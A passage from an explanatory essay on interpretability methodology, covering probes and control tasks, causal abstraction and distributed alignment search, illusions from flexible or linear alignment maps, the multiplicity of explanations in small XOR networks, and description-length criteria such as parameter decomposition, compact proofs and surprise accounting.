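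David Chalmers replied in 1996 that one correct sequence is not enough, because an automaton also specifies what would have happened on other inputs. If the second digit had been 0, the XOR would have stayed at 1, but nothing about the rock corresponds to a different second digit. Chalmers also required a complex state to have parts, each realised by its own part of the physical system, and the physical parts to have the same causal relations as the automaton's parts.

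A trained network is a better candidate than a rock, because a researcher can run it on any input, change any activation and observe the result. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) apply Chalmers's proposal to networks and ask which mappings should count once the causal requirements are imposed.

### What a probe can read

Researchers often look for a variable in a network by training a probe, a classifier that predicts the variable from the network's activations. For example, a probe may predict a word's part of speech from a language model's representation of it. High accuracy may mean that the representation makes the part of speech easy to read, or that the probe has learned to work it out itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, compare probes to craftspeople, whose results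 depend on their skill as well as their materials.

Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks to measure the probe's own contribution. A control task for parts of speech gives each distinct word a random tag, which the language model cannot have learned. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Barez and colleagues explain that when selectivity is low, it is unclear whether the probe has used structure in the representation or something irrelevant to the task. On parts of speech, Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy, which is a reason to prefer simple probes.

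Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue for the opposite policy. To estimate how much information the activations carry about a variable, researchers should use the most accurate probe they can find, however complex, because a weaker one underestimates the amount. This amount does not depend on how hard the information is to extract. If every input has its own activation pattern, a large enough lookup table can recover any variable that the input determines. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues therefore see no difference between finding linguistic structure and learning the task, and they suggest that probing may not be well grounded.

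This is a good argument against treating a probe's accuracy as a measure of what a network has worked out. Simple probes still have a use, because a researcher may want to know what later layers could easily read, which does depend on the difficulty of extraction. *Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020) measures the trade-off between accuracy and complexity instead of fixing either. Its results also depend on the task. On simple tasks such as tagging parts of speech, representations that ignore a word's context seemed to encode more grammar than those of BERT, a language model that uses the context. On the harder task of parsing whole sentences, the representations that use context did far better.

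*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that a random control task isolates what the probe does by itself. A representation that makes a word's identity easy to read will also make its random tag easy to learn, so accuracy on the control task depends partly on the representation. The paper tested a probe that reached 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real task. By this measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, although another test had indicated the opposite.

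### Causal abstraction

Even an easily readable variable may have no effect on the network's output. Causal abstraction therefore compares a network with an algorithm under interventions. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, present it as a theoretical foundation for mechanistic interpretability as a whole. An algorithm H is an abstraction of a network N under a translation τ if, for every input x and every intervention I that τ can translate,

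$$\tau\big(N_I(x)\big)=H_{\tau(I)}\big(\tau(x)\big)$$

In other words, intervening on the network and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating first and intervening on the algorithm.

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the definition with a network that answers yes only if both of its input bits are 1. Its two hidden neurons, H₁ and H₂, hold the pair of input bits rotated by 20 degrees. The network answers yes if H₁ + H₂ − 1.8 is positive.

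| Input bits | H₁ | H₂ | H₁ + H₂ − 1.8 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.80 | no |
| 0, 1 | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | no |
| 1, 0 | 0.94 | 0.34 | −0.52 | no |
| 1, 1 | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | yes |

Suppose the algorithm stores the two bits separately and a researcher treats H₁ as the first bit. She runs the network on the base 0, 1 and replaces H₁ with its value on the donor 1, 1. The algorithm now has two 1s and outputs yes. The network computes 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26 and outputs no. The network's output matches the algorithm's for the other 15 combinations of base and donor, so the interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is 15/16, or 94%, but a network that always outputs no would score 75%. If the researcher rotates the pair (H₁, H₂) back by 20 degrees before each exchange, the two coordinates equal the two input bits, and the outputs match for all 16 combinations.

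### Searching for an alignment

Nobody knows the right rotation of a real network in advance, so Geiger, Wu and colleagues look for it with an algorithm they call distributed alignment search (DAS). It follows what Méloux and colleagues call a "what-then-where" strategy, in which the researcher first proposes an algorithm and then looks for its variables in the network. For a single variable, DAS works as follows:

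1. The researcher chooses a layer with d activations and decides how many coordinates, k, the variable may occupy.
2. She runs the network on a base input and a donor input and records the activations h_b and h_s.
3. She applies an invertible alignment map φ to both, replaces the first k coordinates of the base with those of the donor, and converts the result back to activations:

$$h_{s\to b}=\varphi^{-1}\Big(\varphi(h_s)_{1\ldots k},\ \varphi(h_b)_{k+1\ldots d}\Big)$$

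4. She lets the network continue from these activations. She also runs the algorithm on the base, with its variable set to the value it has on the donor, to obtain the correct answer y.
5. She repeats this for many pairs and adjusts φ by gradient descent to make the correct answers more probable. The network's own weights stay fixed.

The quantity that gradient descent minimises over N pairs is

$$\mathcal L(\varphi)=-\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log p\big(y_n\mid h^{(n)}_{s\to b}\big)$$

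The IIA is then the share of new pairs for which the network's most probable answer matches the algorithm's. In the original method, φ is an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects the activations without stretching them. This restriction follows from the linear representation hypothesis. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes a more general version in which φ may be any learnable invertible function and the leftover coordinates hold activity irrelevant to the algorithm.

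Geiger, Wu and colleagues tested DAS on hierarchical equality, a task from psychology. The network sees two pairs of objects and must judge whether the pairs match, meaning that the objects are the same in both pairs or different in both. DAS found a rotation with an IIA of 100% for an algorithm that compares the objects in each pair and then compares the results. It also reached 100% on a language task, for an algorithm with a variable for whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". But the representation it found for this variable could be split into two, one for the identity of each word. The IIA was therefore 100% even though the network had stored the identities of the words, from which entailment follows, rather than entailment itself.

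### Relabelling four states

A two-bit example shows what happens when φ can be any invertible function. Suppose a network computes the parity of two bits and one of its layers has four distinct states, A to D. We can label each state (v, r), where v is the value of a chosen variable and r is a remainder that keeps the labels distinct.

| Input | State | Label if v is the first bit | Label if v is the second bit | Label if v is the parity |
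|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | A | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 01 | B | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 10 | C | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| 11 | D | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |

Each column corresponds to an algorithm. Two of the algorithms store one bit and combine it with the other later, and the third stores the parity. If v is the second bit, exchanging it with 00 as the base and 01 as the donor changes the label from (0, 0) to (1, 0), which belongs to state B, so the network outputs 1, as the algorithm predicts. If v is the first bit, the same exchange leaves the label unchanged and the network outputs 0, again as predicted. The outputs also match the predictions for every other exchange, so all three algorithms have an IIA of 100%, wherever the four states lie in activation space.

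Other variables require labels that no input produces. For example, an algorithm could store v, which is 1 if both bits are 1 and 0 otherwise, and output 1 if at least one bit is 1 and v = 0. Only state D has v = 1. Transferring this value to the base 01 creates a label that belongs to none of the four states, and the algorithm outputs 0 for this label. The researcher can assign the label to any unused activations from which the network outputs 0. This lets her make the network match any algorithm for parity, even one that stores an irrelevant fact about the input.

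Relabelling also changes what it means to set a variable. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) shows this for two bits. Replacing the coordinates (x₁, x₂) with (x₁ XOR x₂, x₂) turns setting x₁ to 0 into copying the second new coordinate into the first, which no longer sets a coordinate to a fixed value. For models in which each concept has its own group of coordinates, Zaghw and colleagues prove that a change of representation preserves every abstraction of this kind only if it relabels values within each group and at most moves coordinates to new positions. A change that mixes groups breaks at least one abstraction, though a particular one may survive. The theorem therefore determines how much freedom remains once the groups are fixed, but not which groups to start with.

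### Any algorithm for any network

Sutter and colleagues generalise the four-state example. They prove that, under five assumptions, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves it, provided that φ can be any invertible function in each layer. The result covers interventions whose values come from actual inputs, or from earlier interventions of the same kind.

| Assumption | Why the proof needs it |
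|---|---|
| The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are | Infinitely many activation vectors remain unused |
| Different inputs produce different activations in every layer | No layer loses information that the algorithm may need |
| In every layer, some activations lead to each possible output without a tie | The map can find activations that give the required output |
| The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with a neuron to spare in each layer | Each variable gets a coordinate of its own |
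| The network solves the task | Network and algorithm agree when nobody intervenes |

The proof goes through the network layer by layer. Only countably many activation vectors occur in a layer, but there are uncountably many real numbers, so φ can map the vectors so that no two share a value in any coordinate. Each coordinate then identifies the input on its own. The researcher uses one coordinate to represent the algorithm's variable and reads off the variable's value with what is effectively an infinite lookup table.

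An exchange combines a coordinate from the donor with the remaining coordinates from the base. The combination still identifies both inputs, so it determines what the algorithm would output. The inverse of φ then maps it to an unused activation vector from which the rest of the network produces that output. Such a vector always exists because the network is continuous. If one vector gives an output without a tie, the uncountably many vectors close enough to it give the same output.

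In this construction, the map itself looks up both inputs, computes the right answer and selects activations that make the network output it. Sutter and colleagues describe this as a form of extreme overfitting, since the map needs perfect information about the network and every possible input.

The second assumption matters most for the parity example. Identical states after 00 and 11 ruled out the counter, and a network with identical states violates this assumption. The theorem therefore doesn't undermine this kind of evidence, but such evidence may be rare. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights almost surely map different inputs to different activations, if the activations are exact real numbers. Computers round these numbers, so real transformers satisfy the assumption only approximately. The third assumption can also fail, because some language models can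 never rank certain tokens as most probable.

### What flexible maps find in practice

Gradient descent may not find a suitable map even if one exists, so Sutter and colleagues repeated the hierarchical equality experiment with three kinds of map. One only selected neurons, one was an orthogonal matrix, and one was an invertible neural network, which can transform activations nonlinearly. The choice of map reflects an assumption about whether networks store variables in neurons, linear subspaces or some more complicated form.

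The network under study had three layers of 16 neurons. With linear maps, the IIA of the algorithm that compares both pairs fell substantially in the third layer, which suggested that the network no longer stored the two comparisons there. With non-linear maps, the IIA was almost perfect in every layer, so it no longer indicated where the comparisons were stored. The most flexible map also reached an IIA of over 80% on a network with random weights, which had not learned the task. However, for an algorithm that stores the first object unchanged, the IIA stayed near 50% with every map, although further experiments suggested that the network did retain the object's identity. The invertible network was probably too small to use this information.

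They then tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on a task called indirect object identification. A text mentions two people, say Ada and Ben, and continues "Ben gave the book to", so the next word should be "Ada". The hypothesised algorithm stores whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA and uses this to choose the answer. Only the two larger models learned the task, but a non-linear map aligned the algorithm with models of every size, and the alignment was perfect even when the weights were random. The fully trained small models were harder to align than the random ones. Sutter and colleagues suggest that late in training the small models' representations had become too similar to one another for the map to extract the necessary information.

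The theorem does not cover models that fail the task, but the experiment shows that a flexible map can supply the missing ability. An exchange between two different texts changes the activations, so the map may be able to move the model towards the right name.

In the largest model, accuracy on the task began to rise around training step 3,000. A non-linear map with eight layers had a nearly perfect IIA throughout training, while the linear map's IIA rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy. The linear map therefore seems to be the better measure of how the model solves the task, since such a measure should be low while the model can't solve it. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they cannot justify it formally. They also note that the linear map's IIA was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so it too may have learned part of the task.

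### Generalisation as a constraint

The same experiments suggest another way to restrict the maps: consider maps of any form, but accept only those that work on inputs unlike the ones used to find them. Sutter and colleagues found that non-linear maps did well on new texts as long as the names had appeared in training, but the IIA was low when the test used different names. The map had apparently learned what to do with particular names, so it did not describe how the model handles names in general.

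Geiger, Harding and Icard develop this idea into a reply to the theorem. On their account, a system implements an algorithm, relative to a chosen class of translations, if the algorithm is an abstraction of the system after some translation in that class. They accept that if every translation is allowed, almost any network implements every algorithm for its task. They find this tolerable because each translation gives perfect control over the network, at least in principle, and shows how to produce whatever the algorithm predicts. But they deny that every true claim of implementation is a good explanation.

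They illustrate the difference with two circuits for hierarchical equality. One compares the first pair, compares the second pair and then compares the results. The other also compares the first pair but does not use the result, and computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. Relabelling turns the second circuit into the first by defining "the second pair is the same" as "the unused comparison matches the final answer", which gives the right value for every input. But to set the first comparison to "same", a researcher must now fix that variable and also replace the rule for computing the final answer with one that depends only on the second pair.

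Most people would deny that the second circuit works like the first. Geiger, Harding and Icard attribute this reaction to what we expect of an explanation. Suppose a child solves the task with pairs of shapes and pairs of faces. If she compares each pair and then compares the results, she should also be able to solve it with pairs of arrows, provided she can tell up from down. The algorithm lets us predict this only if its variables correspond to something that will process arrows in the same way. A translation made up to fit the shapes and faces already tested gives no reason to expect that they do.

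They think linear maps may be a reasonable choice because later parts of a network can easily read a linearly encoded variable, so the network is more likely to be using it. They cite work by Jing Huang and colleagues in which variables located with linear maps helped predict how a model would behave on variants of a task. They also knew of no variable in a pretrained large language model that required a non-linear map, though researchers had found such variables in small recurrent networks. Sutter and colleagues consider the evidence for non-linear encoding strong and mention that language models represent the days of the week on a circle. A circle lies in a plane, which is a linear subspace, so the disagreement is partly about what counts as linear.

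Requiring an explanation to generalise does not settle which inputs it has to cover. Jørgensen, a critic of causal accounts of interpretability, constructed a small example. A model receives two bits, copies the first to an intermediate variable and copies that variable to the output. The second bit has no effect, but the two bits are equal in all the data. An explanation in which the *second* bit determines the intermediate variable therefore passes every test on the inputs 00 and 11, including interventions that set the intermediate variable to 0 or 1. On the input 10, however, it predicts an output of 0, while the model outputs 1.

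One reply is that the explanation is correct if it states its condition, that the two bits are equal. Jørgensen answers that the condition only guarantees correct predictions. The explanation still names the wrong cause, even for the inputs on which it predicts correctly. In this case a researcher could fix the problem by varying the bits separately, but she would have to suspect it first. By an argument like Moore's, she can never rule it out completely.

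### Dormant pathways

Restricting φ to linear maps blocks the proof of Sutter and colleagues, but linear maps can also create effects that the network does not normally produce. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe how this happens when a researcher exchanges activations along a single direction. If v is a vector of length 1, she changes the base by

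$$h_b'=h_b+\big(v\cdot h_s-v\cdot h_b\big)\,v$$

Suppose a layer has two activations. The first is 1 on the donor and −1 on the base, but no later layer reads it. The second affects the output but is 0 on both inputs, so it is dormant. Exchanging either activation alone changes nothing, as does exchanging both. But a researcher who chooses the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2 obtains

$$h_b'=(-1,0)+\sqrt2\cdot\frac{(1,1)}{\sqrt2}=(0,1)$$

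The second activation is now 1 and the output changes. The difference between the inputs came from an activation that the network ignores, and the effect on the output came from one that does not distinguish them. DAS can easily find such a combination because it searches for directions with the desired effect.

Makelov and colleagues found one in the indirect object identification task. DAS returned a direction in one layer that seemed to encode the position of a name, although earlier work had found that this layer contributed almost nothing to the task. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) notes that exchanging activations along this direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, while exchanging the entire layer slightly increased it (−8% on the same scale).

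Distrusting any direction with a larger effect than the whole layer, a check this comparison suggests, would also flag a direction that Makelov and colleagues considered genuine. They found that direction in the same task, in a different part of the model, and supported it with additional evidence about how the model computes its answer. Looking for unusually large changes to the activations does not help either, as *Whose Effect Is It?* points out, because exchanging one direction never changes the activations by more than exchanging the whole layer. In the example above, the diagonal exchange moved the base by √2, while the full exchange would have moved it by 2.

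In these cases, the layer may instead contain two real encodings of the variable whose effects cancel, so exchanging one of them would reveal something the network does represent. Makelov and colleagues consider this possible but implausible as a general account, because they expect such directions in every layer of a certain type that lies between two components that communicate a variable. They also connect the problem to fact editing in language models, where a small change to a layer's weights can alter a fact even if the layer doesn't seem to store it. They show that such an edit may work by activating a dormant pathway.

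In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that the definition of an illusion also covers explanations that anyone would want to accept. If a network stores a variable along a direction that the next layer reads only in part, some of that direction has no effect on the output, even though the network uses the variable. Wu and colleagues also attribute the cases observed in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The objection shows that a component with no effect on the output doesn't prove an explanation is an illusion. It doesn't apply to the two-activation example, in which the network never uses the difference between the inputs.

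### Parasite features

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that the problem can arise without a dormant pathway. It begins with a thought experiment about a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects in number. The experiment adds one neuron to the model, which is −1 when the subject is masculine and +1 when it is feminine. This neuron has no outgoing connections, so it does not affect the model's behaviour. The model also has a direction that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. An alignment map can pick the diagonal between this direction and the gender neuron. Transferring the value along the diagonal from "the woman" to "the man" then makes the model more likely to continue with "are", as if it had a rule that feminine subjects take plural verbs.

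A parasite feature combines a discriminative direction, which separates the inputs into two groups, with a steering direction, which controls the output. The network itself does not connect the two. Unlike the gender neuron, the discriminative direction may have a real function elsewhere in the network. The steering direction may also be active in normal operation, so the altered activations can look ordinary.

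Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that an invertible linear map can create such a feature whenever both directions exist and the groups are sufficiently compact. Suppose the groups lie beyond +a and −a along the discriminative direction, so that members of different groups differ by at least 2a. To change the output, an exchange between groups may have to move the activations by up to m + t along the steering direction, where m is the largest value that occurs there and t is the threshold for controlling the output. The map must therefore magnify differences by a factor of (m + t)/2a. It magnifies the differences within a group by the same factor, and these must not push any activations across the threshold. If s is the largest difference within a group and g is the smallest distance to the threshold, the condition is

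$$\frac{m+t}{2a}\,s<g$$

For example, if a = 1, m = 2, t = 1, s = 0.2 and g = 1, the left-hand side is 0.3 and the condition holds. The theorem does not require the two directions to be causally connected. A similar result holds under stricter conditions for rotations, which cannot magnify anything.

In their experiments, Sutter, Yao and colleagues used maps that rotate the activations and then apply a linear transformation to only two coordinates. They first looked for the absurd rule about gender and plural verbs in Pythia-1B, a billion-parameter model that handles both gender and number correctly. They found the rule using these maps, which strongly affected the verbs. Pure rotations had a weaker and less consistent effect.

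A second experiment tested the rule people use to carry digits in addition, which a researcher might well propose as the model's algorithm. To add 27 and 64, for example, people add 7 and 4, write down 1 and carry 1 to the tens. In an algorithm with a variable for the carried digit, switching that variable off changes the answer from 91 to 81. The language model Llama 3.1 8B solves over 99% of such problems, but earlier work had failed to align it with this variable using rotations. The slightly more flexible maps succeeded. By the usual standard, this would count as evidence that the model carries ones.

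Sutter, Yao and colleagues moved the activations to points throughout the map's two-dimensional space and recorded the outputs. Problems with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal, while the outputs changed along the perpendicular diagonal. The map for the gender rule had the same structure. By contrast, a map for real subject-verb agreement placed singular and plural subjects in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs.

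They also removed the two dimensions from Llama's activations. Accuracy on addition fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% after removing two random dimensions. If the model depended on this variable to carry ones, accuracy should have fallen much further. As Sutter, Yao and colleagues acknowledge, language models can sometimes compensate for a missing component, so the test is not conclusive. They also report that the same distinction between problems with and without a carry can be linked to changes in the answer other than ten, which no rule for carrying would predict.

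Calling a feature parasitic requires a judgement that the two directions are independent, a notion that Sutter, Yao and colleagues say they use informally. For the gender rule, the judgement comes from knowledge of English, in which a subject's gender does not affect the verb's number. There is no such prior reason to dismiss a carried digit, since a model that adds correctly might well use one. The case against it therefore depends on the geometry and on the effect of removing the two dimensions.

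## When many explanations fit: does simplicity choose between them?

Almost any algorithm fits a network if alignment maps can take any form, but many explanations can fit even when the maps are very simple. Méloux and colleagues showed this by training networks so small that the researchers could list and test most of the candidate explanations. They considered only explanations built from logic gates, such as AND and OR, whose values an observer can read from particular neurons.

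### Counting the explanations of a small network

Méloux and colleagues' main example is a network that computes the XOR of two bits with two hidden layers of three neurons each. Researchers search for explanations with one of two strategies, and the team tried both.

In the "where-then-what" approach, the researcher first looks for a circuit that performs the task by itself and then asks what its neurons compute. Méloux and colleagues ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network deleted and kept those that still computed XOR without error. They then went through each circuit from input to output, looking for logic gates that matched each neuron's activations and followed from the preceding gates.

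The "what-then-where" strategy behind DAS starts with an algorithm and then looks for it in the network. Méloux and colleagues took two formulas for XOR and tried to match each formula's intermediate values to every possible set of neurons. They counted a mapping as perfect if its IIA was 100%, and excluded any mapping that only covered a smaller range of activations than another mapping.

| Strategy | What they counted | Number |
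|---|---|---|
| Where-then-what | Circuits that compute XOR perfectly | 85 |
| Where-then-what | Average number of consistent interpretations per circuit | 535.8 |
| Where-then-what | Interpretations of all circuits together | 45,543 |
| What-then-where | Perfect minimal mappings for the two formulas | 159 |

Both formulas had perfect mappings, so neither strategy led to a single algorithm or a single location.

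A second XOR network of the same size, for which they published full lists, helps to explain these numbers. One of its circuits has 24 interpretations. The activations of both first-layer neurons in this circuit fall as the number of 1s in the input rises. To read such a neuron as a logic gate, an observer has to decide where "true" begins:

| Input | High boundary | Low boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | true | true |
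| 01 or 10 | false | true |
| 11 | false | false |
| Resulting gate | NOR ("neither") | NAND ("not both") |

Every interpretation of the circuit has one neuron of each kind, but the two neurons can swap roles, which doubles the number of interpretations. This ambiguity comes from the hypothesis class, which contains only two-valued variables. A class that included counting could describe both neurons as measures of how few 1s there are.

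Many of the other differences concern combinations of truth values that never occur. NOR cannot be true while NAND is false, so two gates that differ only on this combination fit equally well. If we compare only the truth values that the neurons take on the four actual inputs, the 24 interpretations reduce to six. Those six still differ substantially, for example in whether one second-layer neuron has already computed the XOR.

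When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of minimal mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. The true number of interpretations is higher, because Méloux and colleagues examined only circuits that leave out more than 30% of the network. No network had exactly one interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one minimal mapping.

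Training a network on more gates at once significantly reduced the number of explanations per gate up to four gates, but not beyond. One plausible reason is that a network with more tasks has fewer neurons available for each. Adding noise to the training inputs cut the average number of perfect circuits from 52 to 29, but raised the average number of interpretations from 107,000 to 285,000.

Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. They could not enumerate its circuits, so they examined only the last few layers, which were three neurons wide, and found 3,209 valid circuits there. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers could continue into any of these. The whole network therefore has either no valid circuit of this kind or at least 3,209.

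We cannot infer from these experiments how many explanations fit a language model. A two-bit gate has only four inputs, which gives few chances to rule out a wrong explanation, and the enumerated part of the digit classifier was about as small as the XOR network. The results also don't settle whether a language model would have more or fewer explanations, because language models are much larger than these networks but also perform many more tasks. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models should show why it would.

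### Description length

The usual remedy is to prefer the simplest explanation that fits. Description length gives this a precise meaning:

$$L(H,D)=L(H)+L(D\mid H)$$

The minimum description length (MDL) principle selects the hypothesis H with the smallest total L(H) + L(D|H). L(H) is the number of bits needed to state H, and L(D|H) is the number needed to state the data D given H, for example by listing the exceptions. This is equivalent to using a prior proportional to 2^(−L(H)), in which each additional bit halves a hypothesis's prior probability.

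The number of bits depends on the language, however. Suppose we know that a network outputs 0 for the input 00 and 1 for 01 and 10, but have not tried 11. Both OR and XOR fit. We can describe them in two languages with five symbols each. Both languages have the symbols a, b, AND and NOT. The fifth symbol is OR in the first language and XOR in the second. Each symbol takes 3 bits, and operators come before their arguments, so we need no brackets. The shortest formulas are:

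| Function | Language with OR | Language with XOR |
|---|---|---|
| OR | OR a b (9 bits) | NOT AND NOT a NOT b (18 bits) |
| XOR | AND OR a b NOT AND a b (24 bits) | XOR a b (9 bits) |

The first language favours OR by 15 bits, or about 33,000 to 1. The second favours XOR by 9 bits, or 512 to 1. The two languages therefore lead to opposite predictions for the input 11.

In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff and Andrei Kolmogorov proved that this dependence has a limit when the languages are general-purpose programming languages. Let K_U(x) be the Kolmogorov complexity of x when programs are written in language U. According to their invariance theorem, for any two such languages U and V there is a constant c such that

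$$|K_U(x)-K_V(x)|\le c\quad\text{for every } x$$

The proof works because each language can express an interpreter for the other. We can run a program written in V in U by putting an interpreter for V in front of it. The constant is the length of the longer interpreter.

Because c is the same for every x, it hardly matters when descriptions run to millions of bits, but it can determine which of two short hypotheses counts as simpler. If the interpreters take 1,000 bits each, changing the language can shift the difference in description length between two hypotheses by up to 2,000 bits, which is enough to reverse any ranking of short logic formulas.

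The XOR networks' entire input-output behaviour can be listed in four bits, one for each output, and every formula in the table is longer than that. Description length can favour an algorithm over a list only if there is more to explain, such as many more inputs or the activations inside the network.

The choice of language also affects two results from earlier sections. In Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, it determines whether reversing all of an agent's preferences adds three bits to the description or thirty. Wurgaft and colleagues measured the complexity of a predictor by the size of its compressed code, which is only an upper limit on the length of the shortest program for it. Their parameter β can shrink or stretch the differences in complexity between predictors, but it cannot correct their order if they are ranked wrongly.

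### Why the sparsest circuit did not settle it

Interpretability researchers often measure simplicity by sparsity, or how few components an explanation uses. Méloux and colleagues report that neither simplicity nor sparsity singled out one explanation in their experiments. Judging from their lists, this is probably because the 24 interpretations above all belong to the same circuit, so they are equally sparse. Swapping the roles of the two first-layer neurons also barely changes the description's length, so a penalty on length gives little reason to prefer one version.

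When circuits do differ in size, Méloux and colleagues question whether one extra neuron is enough reason to reject an entirely different explanation. A trained network also may not use the smallest circuit that could do its job. Van Rossem and Saxe's parity network, for example, kept far more states than it needed. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation should have to account for all of the network's states, and should leave out a component only if it shows that the component has no causal role. This requirement constrains which explanations count rather than favouring short ones.

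### Penalising the parts of a network's weights

Parameter decomposition uses description length in the search for mechanisms. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). APD defines a network's mechanisms as the set of components that minimises the description length of the network's behaviour per data point. It writes the weights as a sum of components and estimates which ones the network uses on each input. It looks for components that are simple, and for a set where the network needs only a few at a time. A later version, stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), tests whether components matter by switching them off at random, fully or partly.

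These methods have recovered known mechanisms in toy models, including some that do not line up with individual neurons or layers. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. It divides each weight matrix into rank-one parts, each of which reads from one direction in the activations and writes to one direction. A 768-by-768 matrix has 589,824 entries, while a rank-one part of it can be described with 1,536 numbers.

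A second network estimates how important each part is at each position in a text, on a scale from 0 to 1. The training procedure penalises the total importance, which favours using few parts at a time. This penalty was not enough, because some parts combined two unrelated computations that the model needed on different inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore added a penalty of roughly

$$s\,\log_2(1+s)$$

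for a part that is important at s positions. A part that is important at 100 positions costs 666, but two parts that are important at 50 positions each cost only 567 together. The original penalty is the same in both cases, so only the new one rewards splitting the part.

Even with such penalties, a short description can be entirely wrong. Someone could invent a separate component for every input, designed to give the right output for that input alone. Each input would then need only one component and the outputs would be perfect, but the components would form a lookup table unrelated to how the network works. Bushnaq and colleagues exclude this solution by requiring the output to stay the same when the unimportant components are switched off in any combination and to any degree. The invented components fail this test because they interfere with one another when several are active. During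 training, an adversarial search looks for the combinations that change the output most.

The resulting decomposition had about 10,000 active parts, of which the model needed 205 on average at each position. With all of them switched on, the loss was 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the original model. With only the parts rated important at each position switched on, the loss was 2.94, a level the original model reached after about 12% of its training.

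The decomposition meets the requirement on combinations only approximately. The KL divergence from the original outputs was 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial search and 40.2 after 320 steps. Bushnaq and colleagues would like the decomposition to be more robust, but not completely robust, because an adversary can also combine harmless noise from many inactive parts into a large effect. They have no firm answer on how much robustness is enough.

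A mechanism may consist of several rank-one parts in different matrices. To group them, Bushnaq and colleagues minimise

$$L=\sum_{i=1}^{k}s_i\big(\log_2 k+\alpha\,r_i\big)$$

where k is the number of groups, s_i is the number of positions at which group i is important, and r_i is the number of rank-one parts in it. Naming one of k groups takes log₂ k bits, and α sets the cost of stating what a group contains.

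Suppose that two equally common parts are important together 90% of the time and that there are 10,000 groups. Merging the two shortens the description if α is below about 60. If they are important together only half the time, α must be below about 6.6. At an α of 10, the first pair would count as one mechanism and the second as two. α reflects how much the researcher values short explanations of single inputs compared with short explanations of the whole dataset, and the network does not determine it. Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune it carefully because most parts were interpretable without grouping.

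They also acknowledge that a short description of the weights in use is only a proxy for a short description of the computation, and that nobody has a general measure of how simple a component's computation is.

### Penalising features, proofs and surprise

Description length can also apply to activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) describes activations with a few entries from a large dictionary. If description length counts only the number of entries in use, the ideal dictionary has one entry for every input, which is again a lookup table. In 2024 Kola Ayonrinde, Michael Pearce and Lee Sharkey proposed MDL-SAEs, which also count the bits needed to specify the entries. On handwritten digits, this criterion favoured dictionaries of pen strokes over dictionaries of memorised digits or tiny fragments.

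Another approach measures an explanation by the proof it makes possible. In 2024 Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues studied small transformers that output the largest number in a list. Running such a transformer on every input proves how accurate it is, but there are almost 17 million possible lists of four numbers between 0 and 63. A proof can be much shorter if it uses the transformer's mechanism, which is to attend mostly to the largest number and copy it to the output.

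Such a compact proof is better when it is shorter and when the accuracy it guarantees is closer to the true accuracy. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies across 151 trained transformers. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful explanations gave better guarantees. A wrong explanation can weaken the guarantee but cannot make it false. The main difficulty was that small errors without any simple pattern add up, which weakens the guarantee even when the explanation is broadly right.

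Compact proofs have also helped with an actual disagreement. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, describe two studies of the same algorithmic task whose explanations of the same model seemed valid but contradicted each other. Wilson Wu and colleagues pointed out the conflict in 2024, found structure that both studies had missed, and turned their own explanation into a proof. The proof guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks they trained, while the earlier explanations alone gave no useful guarantee.

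The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit organisation, proposed a related criterion called surprise accounting. It adds the surprise of the explanation itself to the surprise that remains once we accept the explanation. Suppose a network answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions correctly. Without an explanation, each correct answer is as surprising as a coin landing heads, which makes 1,000 bits in total. If an explanation takes 200 bits to state and implies that each answer is correct with a probability of 0.9, the total falls to

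$$200+1000\,\log_2\frac{1}{0.9}\approx 352\text{ bits}$$

The explanation has to derive the 0.9 from the network's weights, not by counting correct answers or fitting a description to the outputs. The derivation does not have to be a proof, so it can treat small unexplained errors as random, in which case they should mostly cancel. ARC illustrated the accounting on a small Boolean circuit, which is much simpler than a trained language model.

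### Other virtues of an explanation

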